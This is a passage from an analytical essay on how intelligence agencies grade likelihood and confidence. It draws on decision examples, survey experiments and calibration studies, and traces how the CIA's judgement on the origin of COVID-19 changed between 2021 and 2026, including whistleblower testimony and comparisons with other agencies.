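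Low confidence does not indicate whether an estimate will rise or fall. The analyst with three records thinks the estimate has a 60 per cent chance of rising to 66.7 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of falling to 50 per cent. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 60 per cent, which is today's estimate. An analyst who expected the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

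Suppose a third analyst has no records of the firm but is convinced that it behaves like other firms in its trade, and so also holds Beta(60, 40). This analyst's range of opinion is as narrow as that of the colleague with 98 records, and one more shipment would move the estimate just as little. Only the reliability of the evidence differs. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring reliability by asking what the analyst would believe on the same evidence after starting with no opinion. Here the answer is Beta(1, 1), or 50 per cent, so the judgement comes entirely from the prior belief, and it is hard to move because the analyst is stubborn rather than well informed.

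The model is limited because it describes a rate, which an analyst can observe repeatedly, whereas a virus entered the human population in one particular way. For a single yes-or-no question, a given piece of evidence moves every 60 per cent estimate by the same amount, whatever the confidence level. If a new report is twice as probable under the favoured explanation as under the other, the odds rise from 3:2 to 6:2, or 75 per cent.

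For such questions, confidence concerns how much new information could change the judgement. If a judgement depends on one informant, discovering that the informant made things up can remove most of the support for it. No single discovery could do that to a judgement supported by 20 independent reports.

A low-confidence estimate can be easy to change in principle and still stay the same for years because no new evidence arrives. Nobody can go back to Wuhan in late 2019 to collect the missing specimens, and a government that holds useful records may never release them. The estimate may then stay the same until analysts reconsider the material they already have.

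### Acting now or waiting

An official who has to decide now, with no chance to learn more, can generally treat the two 60 per cent judgements alike. In standard decision theory, the expected result of an action depends on the probability, however weak the evidence behind it. Many people still prefer known odds to odds they have to guess, but Friedman and Zeckhauser write that most decision theorists regard this preference as a mistake.

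Confidence matters once a decision-maker can wait for more evidence. Suppose a customs chief puts the chance that the next shipment contains banned parts at 60 per cent and will seize it only if that chance is above 55 per cent, but can let one shipment through and inspect it first. If the estimate rests on three records, there is a 40 per cent chance that the inspection will find nothing, which would lower the estimate to 50 per cent and stop the seizure. If it rests on 98 records, a clean shipment would lower the estimate only to 59.4 per cent, and the seizure would go ahead. Inspecting first could therefore prevent a mistaken seizure in the first case, but would only delay the seizure in the second.

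In 2007 President George W. Bush had to decide whether to attack a site at al-Kibar in Syria, where the Syrians were building a nuclear reactor. Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, told him that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme. But Hayden could find no plant for extracting bomb material and no work on a weapon, "so I can only give this to you with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and decided against an attack. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to keep watching. Israel bombed the site later that year.

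Hayden's combination of near-certainty and low confidence makes more sense if he was grading only the direct evidence, although it looks like the combination that makes no sense for the invasion of Freedonia. His certainty came from inference, because a secret reactor with no other obvious use is hard to explain as anything but part of a weapons effort. His low grade reflected the gaps in the direct evidence. An analyst who followed the National Intelligence Council's definitions might have chosen a higher grade, reasoning that the nature of the issue supported a solid judgement.

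In the autumn of 2010 intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95 per cent, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. Morell explained to Obama that the counter-terrorism staff had had recent successes, while the failure over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

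Obama first asked for other ways to find out who lived there. By the spring of 2011, officials had tried what they could but had not identified the occupants, and each extra week increased the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that the evidence was less reliable than it had been for al-Kibar, and that the analysts were less certain and less united. The main change since the autumn was that officials were less likely to learn more.

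Confidence also matters ethically, in ways that expected results do not capture. Many people object to harming someone on a strong hunch, even a well-calibrated one. Courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason, and most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury.

### What officials and other readers make of the grades

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use such distinctions. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 people at the National War College, where mid-career American officers and civilian officials study. The response rate was 88 per cent.

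Each participant read about three proposals: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and limits on air travel after a report of a plot. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the captives were in the compound at either 60 or 75 per cent. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had much or little reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further work could substantially change their estimate. Participants then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including whether leaders should approve the proposal and whether they should gather more information.

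Participants were significantly more willing to act when the probability was higher, when there was less disagreement, and when there was less prospect of change. Better evidence also made them more willing to act, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The prospect of change affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any of the other answers. Average support for waiting varied as follows.

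| | Further work could change the estimate | Further work would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when they thought more work might pay off, whether or not the analysts agreed. When they thought it would not, their wish to delay clearly weakened only if the analysts agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, forecast political events and rated each forecast on the three components, using five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. When they estimated Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, for example, they thought they had unusually good evidence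 and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

Both experiments were surveys, so they show that people can tell the components apart, but not how a president would weigh them in a crisis. The War College participants also had an advantage over most readers, because each got a plain sentence on every component and did not have to interpret the bare words "low confidence".

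Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, ran three experiments with 275, 796 and 510 participants, who read analysts' judgements about overseas military operations. The first two compared ways of presenting the same uncertainty, and participants understood the likelihood phrases better when they could see the numerical ranges they stood for, either in the text or in a separate key.

None of the formats led participants to interpret the confidence levels correctly. Low confidence should lead a reader to put a wider margin around an estimate, but participants did not correctly adjust their margins or their decisions about the operations. In the third experiment, Duke also told them the source of the analyst's uncertainty, and their approval of an operation then corresponded better to the confidence level. Readers can apparently use a confidence level more easily when they know the reason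 for it.

Likelihood words also cause problems, even among professionals. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets how likely it was that various people belonged to an insurgent group. In one task, the only clue was a phrase such as "likely", and most of the phrases came from the British scale.

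| Phrase | Middle of the intended British range | Median answer of the Dutch group |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

The median answers were close to the intended values for most phrases, but individual answers varied widely. Answers for "remote chance" ran from 5 to 65 per cent, and the average gap between the highest and lowest answers was 64 points. The participants were not native English speakers, which may explain why they gave "remote" a much higher probability than "highly unlikely". But NATO allies regularly exchange reports in English, so these differences matter in practice.

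Giving numerical ranges is a fairly clear remedy for misread likelihood words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms on 924 people, including printing the range in brackets after the phrase. Mandel and Irwin's *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment with 1,202 people, which used a NATO scale to compare words alone, words with ranges, and ranges alone. Readers came significantly closer to the intended meaning in both versions with numbers.

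Another approach is to choose words based on how people already understand them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that readers understood a vocabulary built this way better than the official American and British ones.

The CIA's public statement in January 2025 gave neither a range nor a reason for the low-confidence rating, so readers lacked both of the aids that helped in these experiments.

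### Two ways to misread the statement

On 25 January 2025 a Daily Mail headline read "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", and described this as a reversal after "years of denial" under President Biden. The CIA had judged, with low confidence, that a lab origin was more likely than a natural one, and it still considered both possible. The headline left out these qualifications and presented the lab origin as fact. "Denial" was also wrong, because the agency had previously declined to choose between the two explanations.

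Science Feedback rightly rated the headline misleading, but its own verdict was slightly inaccurate. It said the CIA found a lab leak "more plausible than before", whereas the spokesperson had compared a laboratory origin with a natural one, not with the agency's earlier estimate. The CIA's estimate may well have risen, but an agency can go from no position to a cautious preference without changing its probabilities much. A fair headline might have been "CIA leans towards lab origin for COVID-19, on weak evidence".

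The opposite error is to read "low confidence" as "probably false". That reading would turn the CIA's slight preference for a research-related origin into a preference for a natural one, which the agency did not express. The mistake is easy to make because in everyday English, having little confidence in a story usually means doubting it. Bush avoided this mistake over al-Kibar. He took Hayden's low confidence as a reason not to bomb, and there is no sign that he concluded the reactor was harmless.

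People who already prefer one explanation have a motive to misrepresent the judgement. Those who favour a laboratory origin can leave out its low confidence level, and those who favour an animal origin can quote only the confidence level.

### How often the estimates come true

Analysts' caution about their own judgements matters more if their estimates are usually accurate, and the most encouraging evidence that they are comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from a government unit that wrote strategic assessments, mainly about the Middle East, between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, and subject experts determined what had happened.

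The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. The forecast events were not evenly split between those that happened and those that did not, so someone who always guessed the more common outcome would have been right only about 60 per cent of the time. The analysts also seldom gave probabilities near 50 per cent, which are of little use.

Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of it by making the numbers more extreme, for example by reading 75 per cent as 90. This reduced the average gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted the correction to these same forecasts,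 so it might work less well on new ones.

The study left out about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to score cleanly, and about 16 per cent of all forecasts, which used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes repeated the analysis with cautious values for these, accuracy fell only slightly.

Friedman's survey of 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, however, found that they were overconfident (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Results were much the same for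 participants who answered in words such as "likely" instead of percentages. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

Differences between the studies help explain the contrast with Canada. Friedman measured quick intuitions, mostly about present facts, from people who were not all analysts, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists. A reviewed assessment is probably more trustworthy than an official's quick interpretation of it.

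American analysts' written judgements fall somewhere in between. Friedman reports that Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates and found them quite overconfident at first but better over time. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports by US intelligence analysts. The forecasts were expressed in words, so experienced analysts who had not taken part in the comparison translated them into probabilities. The forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall, though some of that error may come from the translation.

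Mandel and Barnes scored likelihoods, as did Friedman's survey, so their results do not show whether the confidence grades mean anything. According to the 2019 National Intelligence University paper, the agencies' guidance had not shown, after some 15 years of debate and revision, that the grades give accurate insight into the uncertainty around a judgement.

Counting how often low-confidence judgements come true would only partly test them. The analyst with 3 shipment records and the analyst with 98 should both be right about six times in ten if their estimates are sound. If low-confidence "likely" judgements came true clearly less often than high-confidence ones, the analysts would have failed to allow for their own doubts when they chose the word "likely".

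If confidence levels are informative, low-confidence estimates should change more, and more often, than high-confidence ones as new reports come in. Testing this would require successive versions of many assessments, each recording both the likelihood and the confidence level. The agencies hold such files, but most are classified. For the origin of COVID-19, even the agencies have no established answer to check their estimates against.

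## Establishing what changed: the CIA and the origin of COVID-19

Although nobody can yet confirm whether the CIA's judgement about the origin of COVID-19 is correct, anyone can compare it with the agency's earlier judgements. The simplest way is to make a table with a column for each version and rows for when analysts finished the work, when the public saw it, the likelihood, the confidence level, any new evidence, who ordered the analysis and who released it.

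The two dates need separate lines because one CIA director asked for this analysis and another published it. An entry that nobody has documented is best marked "unknown", since a guess can prejudge the conclusion. It also helps to note who supplied each entry, because several dates in the CIA's record come only from James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who testified to the Senate's homeland security committee on 13 May 2026. Senators Paul and Johnson, both Republicans on that committee, sent his written statement to Ratcliffe the next day (Paul and Johnson, 2026).

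| | August 2021 | 2023 | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis finished | Between 12 and 17 August (Erdman) | About March (Erdman) | Between November 2024 and 20 January 2025 | No new analysis announced |
| Published | 27 August | June | 25 January | 13 May |
| Likelihood | None (no-call) | None (no-call) | Research-related origin "more likely" than a natural one | "Most likely" a lab leak |
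| Confidence level | None | None | Low | Not stated |
| Both origins still plausible? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| New evidence | Unknown | Conflicting reports in 2022 (Erdman) | None | None cited |
| Who ordered it | Biden, as a 90-day study by all the agencies | Unknown | Burns and the Biden administration | Does not apply |
| Who released it | ODNI | ODNI | Ratcliffe | A CIA spokesperson |

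The CIA's change of position became public on 25 January 2025, two days after Ratcliffe took the oath, but two accounts place the change itself in Burns's last months as director. Erdman dates it to November 2024. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the agency reached its conclusion "in the final days of the Biden administration" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins*, 2025). The two accounts may describe the beginning and end of the same piece of work, but neither gives an exact date.

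Ratcliffe, who was director of national intelligence in Trump's first term, told Congress in 2023 that a laboratory leak was the only explanation of the virus's origin with credible support from intelligence, science and common sense. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Chairman Paul Delivers Opening Remarks During Whistleblower Hearing*, he also blamed partisan politics, and analysts' disagreement with Trump's policies, for "illegitimate roadblocks to the truth". The CIA's analysts could therefore know his view of the virus's origin, and that he suspected people like them of bias, well before he became their director.

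Cotton praised Ratcliffe for keeping a promise to release the conclusion. This suggests Ratcliffe knew of it before he took office, or at least had promised to publish whatever the agency had. The praise is not evidence that he shaped the analysis, which by every account predates his tenure.

### Erdman's account

From the spring of 2025 until April 2026, Erdman worked for the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force that Gabbard set up at ODNI, and led its inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. He was not one of the analysts, and he relied on emails and other documents that his team read there and on CIA staff who came to the team as whistleblowers.

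The first entry on CIA analysts' views in his chronology is for February 2021, when some with training in the life sciences were leaning towards a laboratory origin. He wrote that discussion with other agencies pushed them back to no consensus. Someone at the National Intelligence Council predicted in an email that the CIA would probably choose a laboratory origin if it could choose at all.

Erdman gave two slightly different accounts of what happened that August, near the end of Biden's 90-day study. He wrote in his statement that the CIA changed its assessment from a laboratory incident to "a non-consensus determination" between 12 and 17 August. At the hearing he said that on 12 August the agency "was considering calling this a lab leak", according to the transcript in Rev's *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*. The spoken version is weaker, because considering a conclusion and deciding against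 it is not a reversal. In both versions, the CIA was taking no position by 17 August, ten days before ODNI published the study's key takeaways. Erdman said his team had "no idea why that changed", because the CIA would not hand over the records.

An email that ODNI released a month after the hearing suggests that outside review may have contributed to the CIA's no-call. On 19 July 2021 an official organising outside review of the study wrote that the Biological Sciences Experts Group, a panel of scientists who advise the agencies, would review the draft on 9 August. Other outside reviewers would ideally read it between 9 and 13 August. If that schedule held, comments were arriving in the same days that the CIA settled on a no-call. Analysts are right to drop a conclusion after sound criticism, but Erdman and Paul argue that some members of the panel had a stake in the answer because they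 worked with the Wuhan laboratory or depended on the same research funding. The email gives only the plan, so the link between the review and the no-call is a guess.

Erdman also wrote that after the study came out, one of the CIA's top scientists told Biden that all five scientific pillars of the analysis favoured a laboratory leak. If that is right, Biden heard the case for a laboratory leak even though the CIA had made no call.

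Erdman's most serious allegation concerns the CIA's second review of the question. New information surfaced in 2022, and the agency had ten people on the review, seven of them technical specialists. Late that year the team's draft went to the front office of the agency's weapons and counter-proliferation centre. According to his sources, eight of the ten supported a laboratory origin with low confidence, and one analyst was willing to say medium. A day later a new intelligence report came out that allegedly contradicted the 2022 information, and the team had to reassess.

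In March 2023 most of the team, including six of the seven specialists, still favoured a laboratory origin. Managers without subject expertise then replaced the conclusion with the line "we may never precisely know the origin of SARS-CoV-2". Someone edited the draft at 1:53 a.m., and the tracked changes do not record who. Two analysts complained to the ombudsman for analytic integrity. The most senior specialist objected in writing and refused to work further on COVID-19.

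The last entry is for November 2024. Erdman's sources told him that the leaders of the CIA and of the centre instructed analysts to choose between an animal origin and a laboratory origin, and that the choice was not based on significant new information.

### The CIA's reply

While the hearing was still going on, CIA spokesperson Liz Lyons called it "dishonest political theater masquerading as a congressional hearing" and noted that Erdman had already testified behind closed doors, according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. NTD's *CIA Analysts Believed COVID-19 Came From Lab, Leaders Buried Assessments* reported that her statement also said the CIA had already assessed that "COVID-19 most likely originated from a lab leak", and that efforts to undermine this conclusion were disingenuous.

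In the words these outlets quoted, Lyons did not address Erdman's dates or the rewritten draft. She did restate the January 2025 judgement in stronger terms, saying "most likely" instead of "more likely" and describing a lab leak instead of a research-related origin. She also left out the low confidence and the statement that a natural origin remains plausible. The agency's own spokesperson was now making much the same cuts that headline writers had made in 2025.

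She presented this as the existing assessment, so the wording probably became firmer without any new analysis. A social media post is weak evidence of what analysts think. But someone who relied only on the latest statement would record a much firmer judgement than the CIA is known to have reached.

### How far to trust the testimony

Several features of Erdman's account make it more credible. He testified under oath and subpoena while still a CIA employee. He gave details that the agency could easily disprove if they were false, such as the time of the edit. He also rejected claims that would have helped his side. He said that nobody had bribed the analysts, contradicting an earlier whistleblower allegation, and that he had found no "smoking gun" showing that officials planned a cover-up. He wrote that the analysts who favoured a laboratory origin each received a performance award of $1,500,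 while at least one non-specialist who favoured an animal origin received four times as much. He asked for scrutiny of the awards but did not treat them as proof.

The core of the story also predates the hearing. In a December 2023 television interview, which is among the documents ODNI later released, Paul said that seven CIA scientists had voted six to one for a laboratory origin and that their superiors had reversed their conclusion. So nobody invented the claim to explain the 2025 judgement. Paul's and Erdman's versions may still come from the same few people, in which case they count as one report.

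There are other reasons to treat Erdman's account with caution. His knowledge is second-hand, and he saw ODNI's files but not the CIA's, so he had the complaints but not the managers' answers. He co-founded Feds for Freedom, a group that opposed COVID-19 vaccine mandates. In his written statement, he says that "amateur internet sleuths" were among those who got the origin right, which assumes an answer to the question the agencies could not settle. He also calls a 2019 pandemic exercise "curiously similar" to later events. No Democrat on the committee questioned him, so nobody tested his account in public.

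U.S. Right to Know's report of the hearing quotes Erdman as saying that the agency's scientists settled on a laboratory origin "multiple times" from 2021 to 2023, but the quotation comes from Paul's opening remarks. Erdman's own chronology lists leanings in early 2021, a disputed draft position that August, and one review in 2022 and 2023.

### What ODNI released in June 2026

On 18 June 2026, shortly before she left office, Gabbard released 67 documents totalling 391 pages under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The release focused on Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases when the pandemic began. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the documents exposed his "direct role in influencing and manipulating" the agencies' assessments.

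The first thing to check about the August 2021 change is the dates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Document Index* (2026) lists four documents dated between 11 and 19 August 2021. The dates fit, but judging by their titles, all four concern a different matter, a whistleblower's complaint that Fauci had given Congress false testimony about his institute's research funding. The index also needs care because it includes an email dated 26 July 2026, more than five weeks after the release.

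Emails from earlier that summer show part of how officials ran the study. On 19 July, an official drafting the outline wrote that they would not yet send it out electronically, "to avoid influencing individual agencies' internal discussions". Officials discussing outside reviewers mentioned Fauci more than anyone else. A colleague ruled him out because he would read the finished paper as a policymaker and because many people would see a conflict of interest.

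A CIA email from October 2023 describes the only briefing on the virus's origin that the agency had a record of giving Fauci, a secure video call of about 40 minutes on 4 June 2021. He commented on points in the analyst's presentation and recommended a group of American scientists, some of whom the CIA's centre had already met or planned to meet. The agency had no record of him visiting headquarters to discuss the subject.

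These documents show that Fauci had access and gave advice, but not that he changed a judgement. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, checked the press release against the numbered documents and found no intelligence assessment that research with Fauci's funding had started the pandemic, and no virus from that research that could have become SARS-CoV-2. The release's opening sentence also treats the leak as established, calling the Wuhan work "widely viewed as the source" of an unintentional leak (Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Press Releases 2026* (2026)), whereas the CIA had published only a low-confidence preference that left both origins open.

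ODNI also accused Fauci of lying in 2024, when he was asked about contacts with intelligence agencies over viral research and answered "not to my knowledge about COVID". DiResta checked the transcript and found that he immediately added that agencies had briefed him about possible laboratory activity, but the press release left this out.

DiResta goes a little too far in the other direction. She concludes that the agencies kept Fauci "at arm's length", and quotes an official who asked in July 2021 whether to accept a policymaker's suggestions about whom to consult. She does not mention Erdman's account of the reply, in which the officer in charge of the study said that Fauci should count as a subject-matter expert. Erdman says that the agencies then followed the recommendations. They kept Fauci out of the formal review but seem to have used his list of names. DiResta also cites an ODNI official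 who found it "kind of laughable" that Republicans thought the agencies had ignored experts friendly to the laboratory theory, but that official was defending work that he or she had helped to present.

One of the documents is relevant to the rewritten CIA draft. According to DiResta, an email about a tense briefing for the House Intelligence Committee mentions the allegation that the CIA had paid analysts not to choose a laboratory, but attributes the missing judgement to new information that arrived the day before publication and delayed the assessment. Erdman gives nearly the same account of late 2022, saying that a new report arrived a day after the draft went up for review. The two accounts may describe different events, because DiResta places the briefing in 2021 while ODNI's index dates the email to September 2024. If they describe the same event, the two sides agree that a report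 interrupted the draft but disagree about whether it justified the interruption. The specialists who spoke to Erdman's team said the report did not contradict the body of evidence gathered since 2020.

### The records that remain closed

The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 required ODNI to declassify "any and all" information about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. ODNI responded with a five-page summary. Avril Haines, then its director, told the law's sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, that the office had declassified what it could without endangering sources and methods. Erdman testified that the National Intelligence Council was writing a longer classified report at the time and could have published a redacted version, but wrote a separate paper instead.

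He also said that ODNI was preparing about 2,000 pages for a first release, with many more to follow. The 391 pages released a month later would be about a fifth of that batch, if both figures count the same material. Some of those pages were published scientific papers, press releases and news clippings. Reporters at U.S. Right to Know have pursued these files since 2020, and by May 2026 the group had filed more than 220 requests and 45 lawsuits for records from the CIA, ODNI, the FBI and other agencies. The group says the CIA has repeatedly withheld or heavily redacted documents, or refused to confirm that they exist.

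The dispute follows party lines less neatly than the hearing did. Erdman is complaining about the CIA under Ratcliffe, which refused to give documents to a task force under Gabbard, who is also a Trump appointee. When the task force closed in January 2026, its COVID-19 work passed to the National Intelligence Council, which Erdman accuses of favouring an animal origin.

### Four explanations against the dates

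Four explanations for the CIA's move from a no-call to a low-confidence preference can be tested against the record. They can overlap, because the change in the agency's position and the decision to publish it may have had different causes.

The explanation that reached reporters in January 2025 was that the CIA had reassessed the same evidence, as in the Associated Press article *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab*. This accounts for the lack of new intelligence and the low confidence level, since a judgement based on weak evidence can change when someone reviews it.

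It does not explain the timing. By Erdman's account, the analysts had already reviewed the evidence in 2022 and again by March 2023, and most of them favoured a laboratory origin both times. If so, the change in November 2024 was the instruction, which required them to choose.

The significance of the 2025 judgement depends largely on who did the work in 2024. Erdman says that the CIA retaliated against the analysts who had favoured a laboratory origin and that they no longer work as analysts in the centre, but he does not say when they left. If they had gone by November 2024, a largely different group reached the same preference, which would lend it some support. If they were still there, the 2025 judgement may have done little more than repeat the 2022 draft.

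The change may have reversed an earlier suppression. The judgement Ratcliffe published favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, as did the 2022 draft, by Erdman's account. Suppression would explain why the agency could reach that judgement without new evidence.

The evidence for suppression is stronger for 2023, when there was a rewritten sentence, an unattributed edit and two formal complaints, than for 2021, when there are only two dates and a missing explanation. Even so, the managers may have had an honest reason. "Probably a laboratory, low confidence" is close to "we may never know", and a cautious manager with a contradictory new report could prefer the second. The two statements are also compatible. In January 2025 intelligence officials told the Associated Press that the question might never be resolved, on the same day that the agency published its preference for a laboratory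 origin. The managers could have added their sentence to the specialists' conclusion, but according to Erdman they replaced the conclusion with it, and that choice most needs explaining.

Erdman relies on head counts, eight out of ten and six out of seven. Yet in the same statement he criticises managers for counting analysts on each side, and the National Intelligence Council for settling its position by a vote of five to one. It is useful to know what most specialists concluded, but their reasons, which are still classified, would be more useful.

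Suppression also doesn't easily explain why the conclusion resurfaced. Burns was director in August 2021, March 2023 and November 2024, so the leadership accused of burying the conclusion also ordered the work that brought it back. Paul argues that the outgoing administration wanted a "cleanup operation" so that officials could leave claiming there was nothing more to find. But the Biden administration left office without publishing the result, and a classified paper would do little to settle a public argument.

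Ratcliffe's record makes it reasonable to suspect that the CIA aligned its judgement with the views of its new director. This explanation accounts for the speed of the release and perhaps for the firmer wording of May 2026. Klepper reported that China's embassy in Washington immediately made a similar charge, saying that the report had no credibility and objecting to the "politicization" of the question.

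The order of events counts against the explanation that the analysts changed their minds because Ratcliffe took over. Managers may still have wanted a position on file before he asked for one. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024 and named Ratcliffe as his choice for the CIA a week later, and Erdman says only that the order to choose an origin came that month. However, managers reportedly told analysts to choose one of the two origins without saying which. The resulting judgement also carried the lowest confidence grade and kept the natural origin open, so it gave only weak support to Ratcliffe, who had called the laboratory the only credible explanation. If Erdman is right about 2021 and 2022, the preference for a laboratory origin had also existed for years under a president and a director who showed no sign of wanting it.

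**A change only in what was published.** The only change on 25 January 2025 was that Ratcliffe declassified an existing assessment. He had an obvious reason to publish a conclusion he agreed with, and nobody knows whether he would have been as quick to publish one that favoured an animal market.

The CIA's official position moved from no judgement to a preference some time after March 2023, so publication alone cannot explain the change. If Erdman's head counts are right, though, most of the analysts involved had hardly changed their views since late 2022, and the change happened above them. In that case, the most likely sequence is that a majority of specialists leaned towards a laboratory origin, managers declined to adopt that view in 2023, their superiors required a choice in late 2024, and a new director published it within two days. Without Erdman's testimony, only the last two steps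 have any support, and the reason the superiors required a choice would still be unknown.

A few records would settle most of this: the CIA's correspondence from 12 to 17 August 2021, the editing history of the 2023 draft, the ombudsman's response to the two complaints, and the instruction sent to analysts in November 2024. The classified assessment may be the most useful, because under ICD 203 it should contain the CIA's account of what changed.

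## Comparing bodies that do not answer to the new leader

The records that would explain the CIA's change of position are still secret, but several bodies that Ratcliffe does not run have judged the same question.

When an intelligence judgement changes under a new leader, it helps to compare it with the judgements of bodies that do not answer to that leader. A new leader can bend an assessment only in a body where he or she has authority, and only once the staff know who is coming, whereas new evidence should affect every body that sees it. If bodies outside the leader's control changed their judgements in the same direction, or had already done so, the leader is a weaker explanation for the change.

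For COVID-19, the date of a judgement matters as much as the body that made it. Ratcliffe directs only the CIA, but since 20 January 2025 every US intelligence agency has answered to Trump, who had blamed a laboratory for years. If another US agency concluded in spring 2025 that the virus came from a laboratory, that would therefore be little evidence that the CIA had acted freely. Foreign judgements, and American ones made before 20 January 2025, are more useful.

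| Body | Date of judgement | Likelihood | Confidence | Government in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | May 2020 (public June 2026) | "Equal weight" on three scenarios, two of them involving a laboratory | Not known | Trump, first term |
| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020 (public March 2025) | Laboratory accident, 80–95% | Not known | Merkel |
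| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | August 2021 | Natural origin "most likely" | Low | Biden |
| FBI | August 2021 | Laboratory "most likely" | Moderate | Biden |
| Energy Department | Reported February 2023 | Laboratory "most likely" | Low | Biden |
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | June 2023 | Natural origin "most likely" | Not published | Biden |
| Survey of 168 experts | Published 2024 | Natural origin, 77% on average | Does not apply | None |
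| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 17 January 2025 | Still favoured a natural origin | Not published | Biden |
| World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group | June 2025 | Evidence favours a natural origin, laboratory not excluded | Not graded | None |

### The American agencies

ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gives some of the reasons why intelligence bodies were split in August 2021. The five that favoured a natural origin gave weight to the many ways people could have caught the virus from animals, and to signs that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. The one agency that favoured a laboratory origin gave weight to the inherent risks of work on coronaviruses. Analysts at three others could not agree.

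In its next report, published in June 2023, ODNI (2023) named two agencies that favoured a laboratory origin, the FBI and the Energy Department, and said they had reached this view "for different reasons". The CIA and one other agency remained undecided. ProPublica, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the Energy Department had previously been undecided and had changed its position with low confidence because of new intelligence, while the FBI held its view with moderate confidence.

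The 2023 report gives no confidence levels. Accounts that attach "low confidence" to the natural-origin agencies in 2023 are using the 2021 grade. That grade may still be right, but an agency can change its confidence level without changing its conclusion.

The third set of positions comes from a National Intelligence Council memo dated 17 January 2025, which ODNI released in June 2026 after a lawsuit. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Energy Department, while the council and four other agencies still favoured a natural origin. Two agencies, whose names ODNI blacked out, had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting.

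The memo is dated three days before Trump's inauguration and six days before Ratcliffe took the oath, so the CIA had put its new position on paper under the old leadership. DocCheck, a German medical website, wrote that Ratcliffe had the agency's assessment changed in January, but it had already changed when he had it published.

Between 2021 and 2025 the laboratory side grew from one body to two and then three, and both newcomers had previously been undecided. The natural side stayed at five throughout. (ODNI has never named the four agencies on that side, so two could in theory have swapped places.)

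Earlier judgements by other agencies weaken the case that Ratcliffe caused the CIA's preference. The Energy Department had moved from no position to a low-confidence laboratory judgement about two years before, under a Democratic president and a Democratic energy secretary. The FBI had favoured a laboratory origin even earlier. Its director at the time, Christopher Wray, was a Trump appointee, but he was serving under Biden, and the White House had no obvious wish for that answer.

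The agencies updated their joint analysis in March 2023, after newspapers had reported the Energy Department's change. The other agencies presumably had a chance to consider the same intelligence, yet none of those that favoured a natural origin appears to have switched. This pattern does not show that new evidence was steadily persuading everyone. Whatever convinced the Energy Department was probably not very strong, or it mattered only to people who already saw the problem in a certain way.

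### Lawrence Livermore's early paper

The Livermore analysts finished their paper on 27 May 2020, nearly five years before the CIA's announcement. They found these conditions for a leak in Wuhan: access to a closely related virus, a method for altering coronaviruses, experiments with the human receptor that the virus uses to enter cells, and safety lapses.

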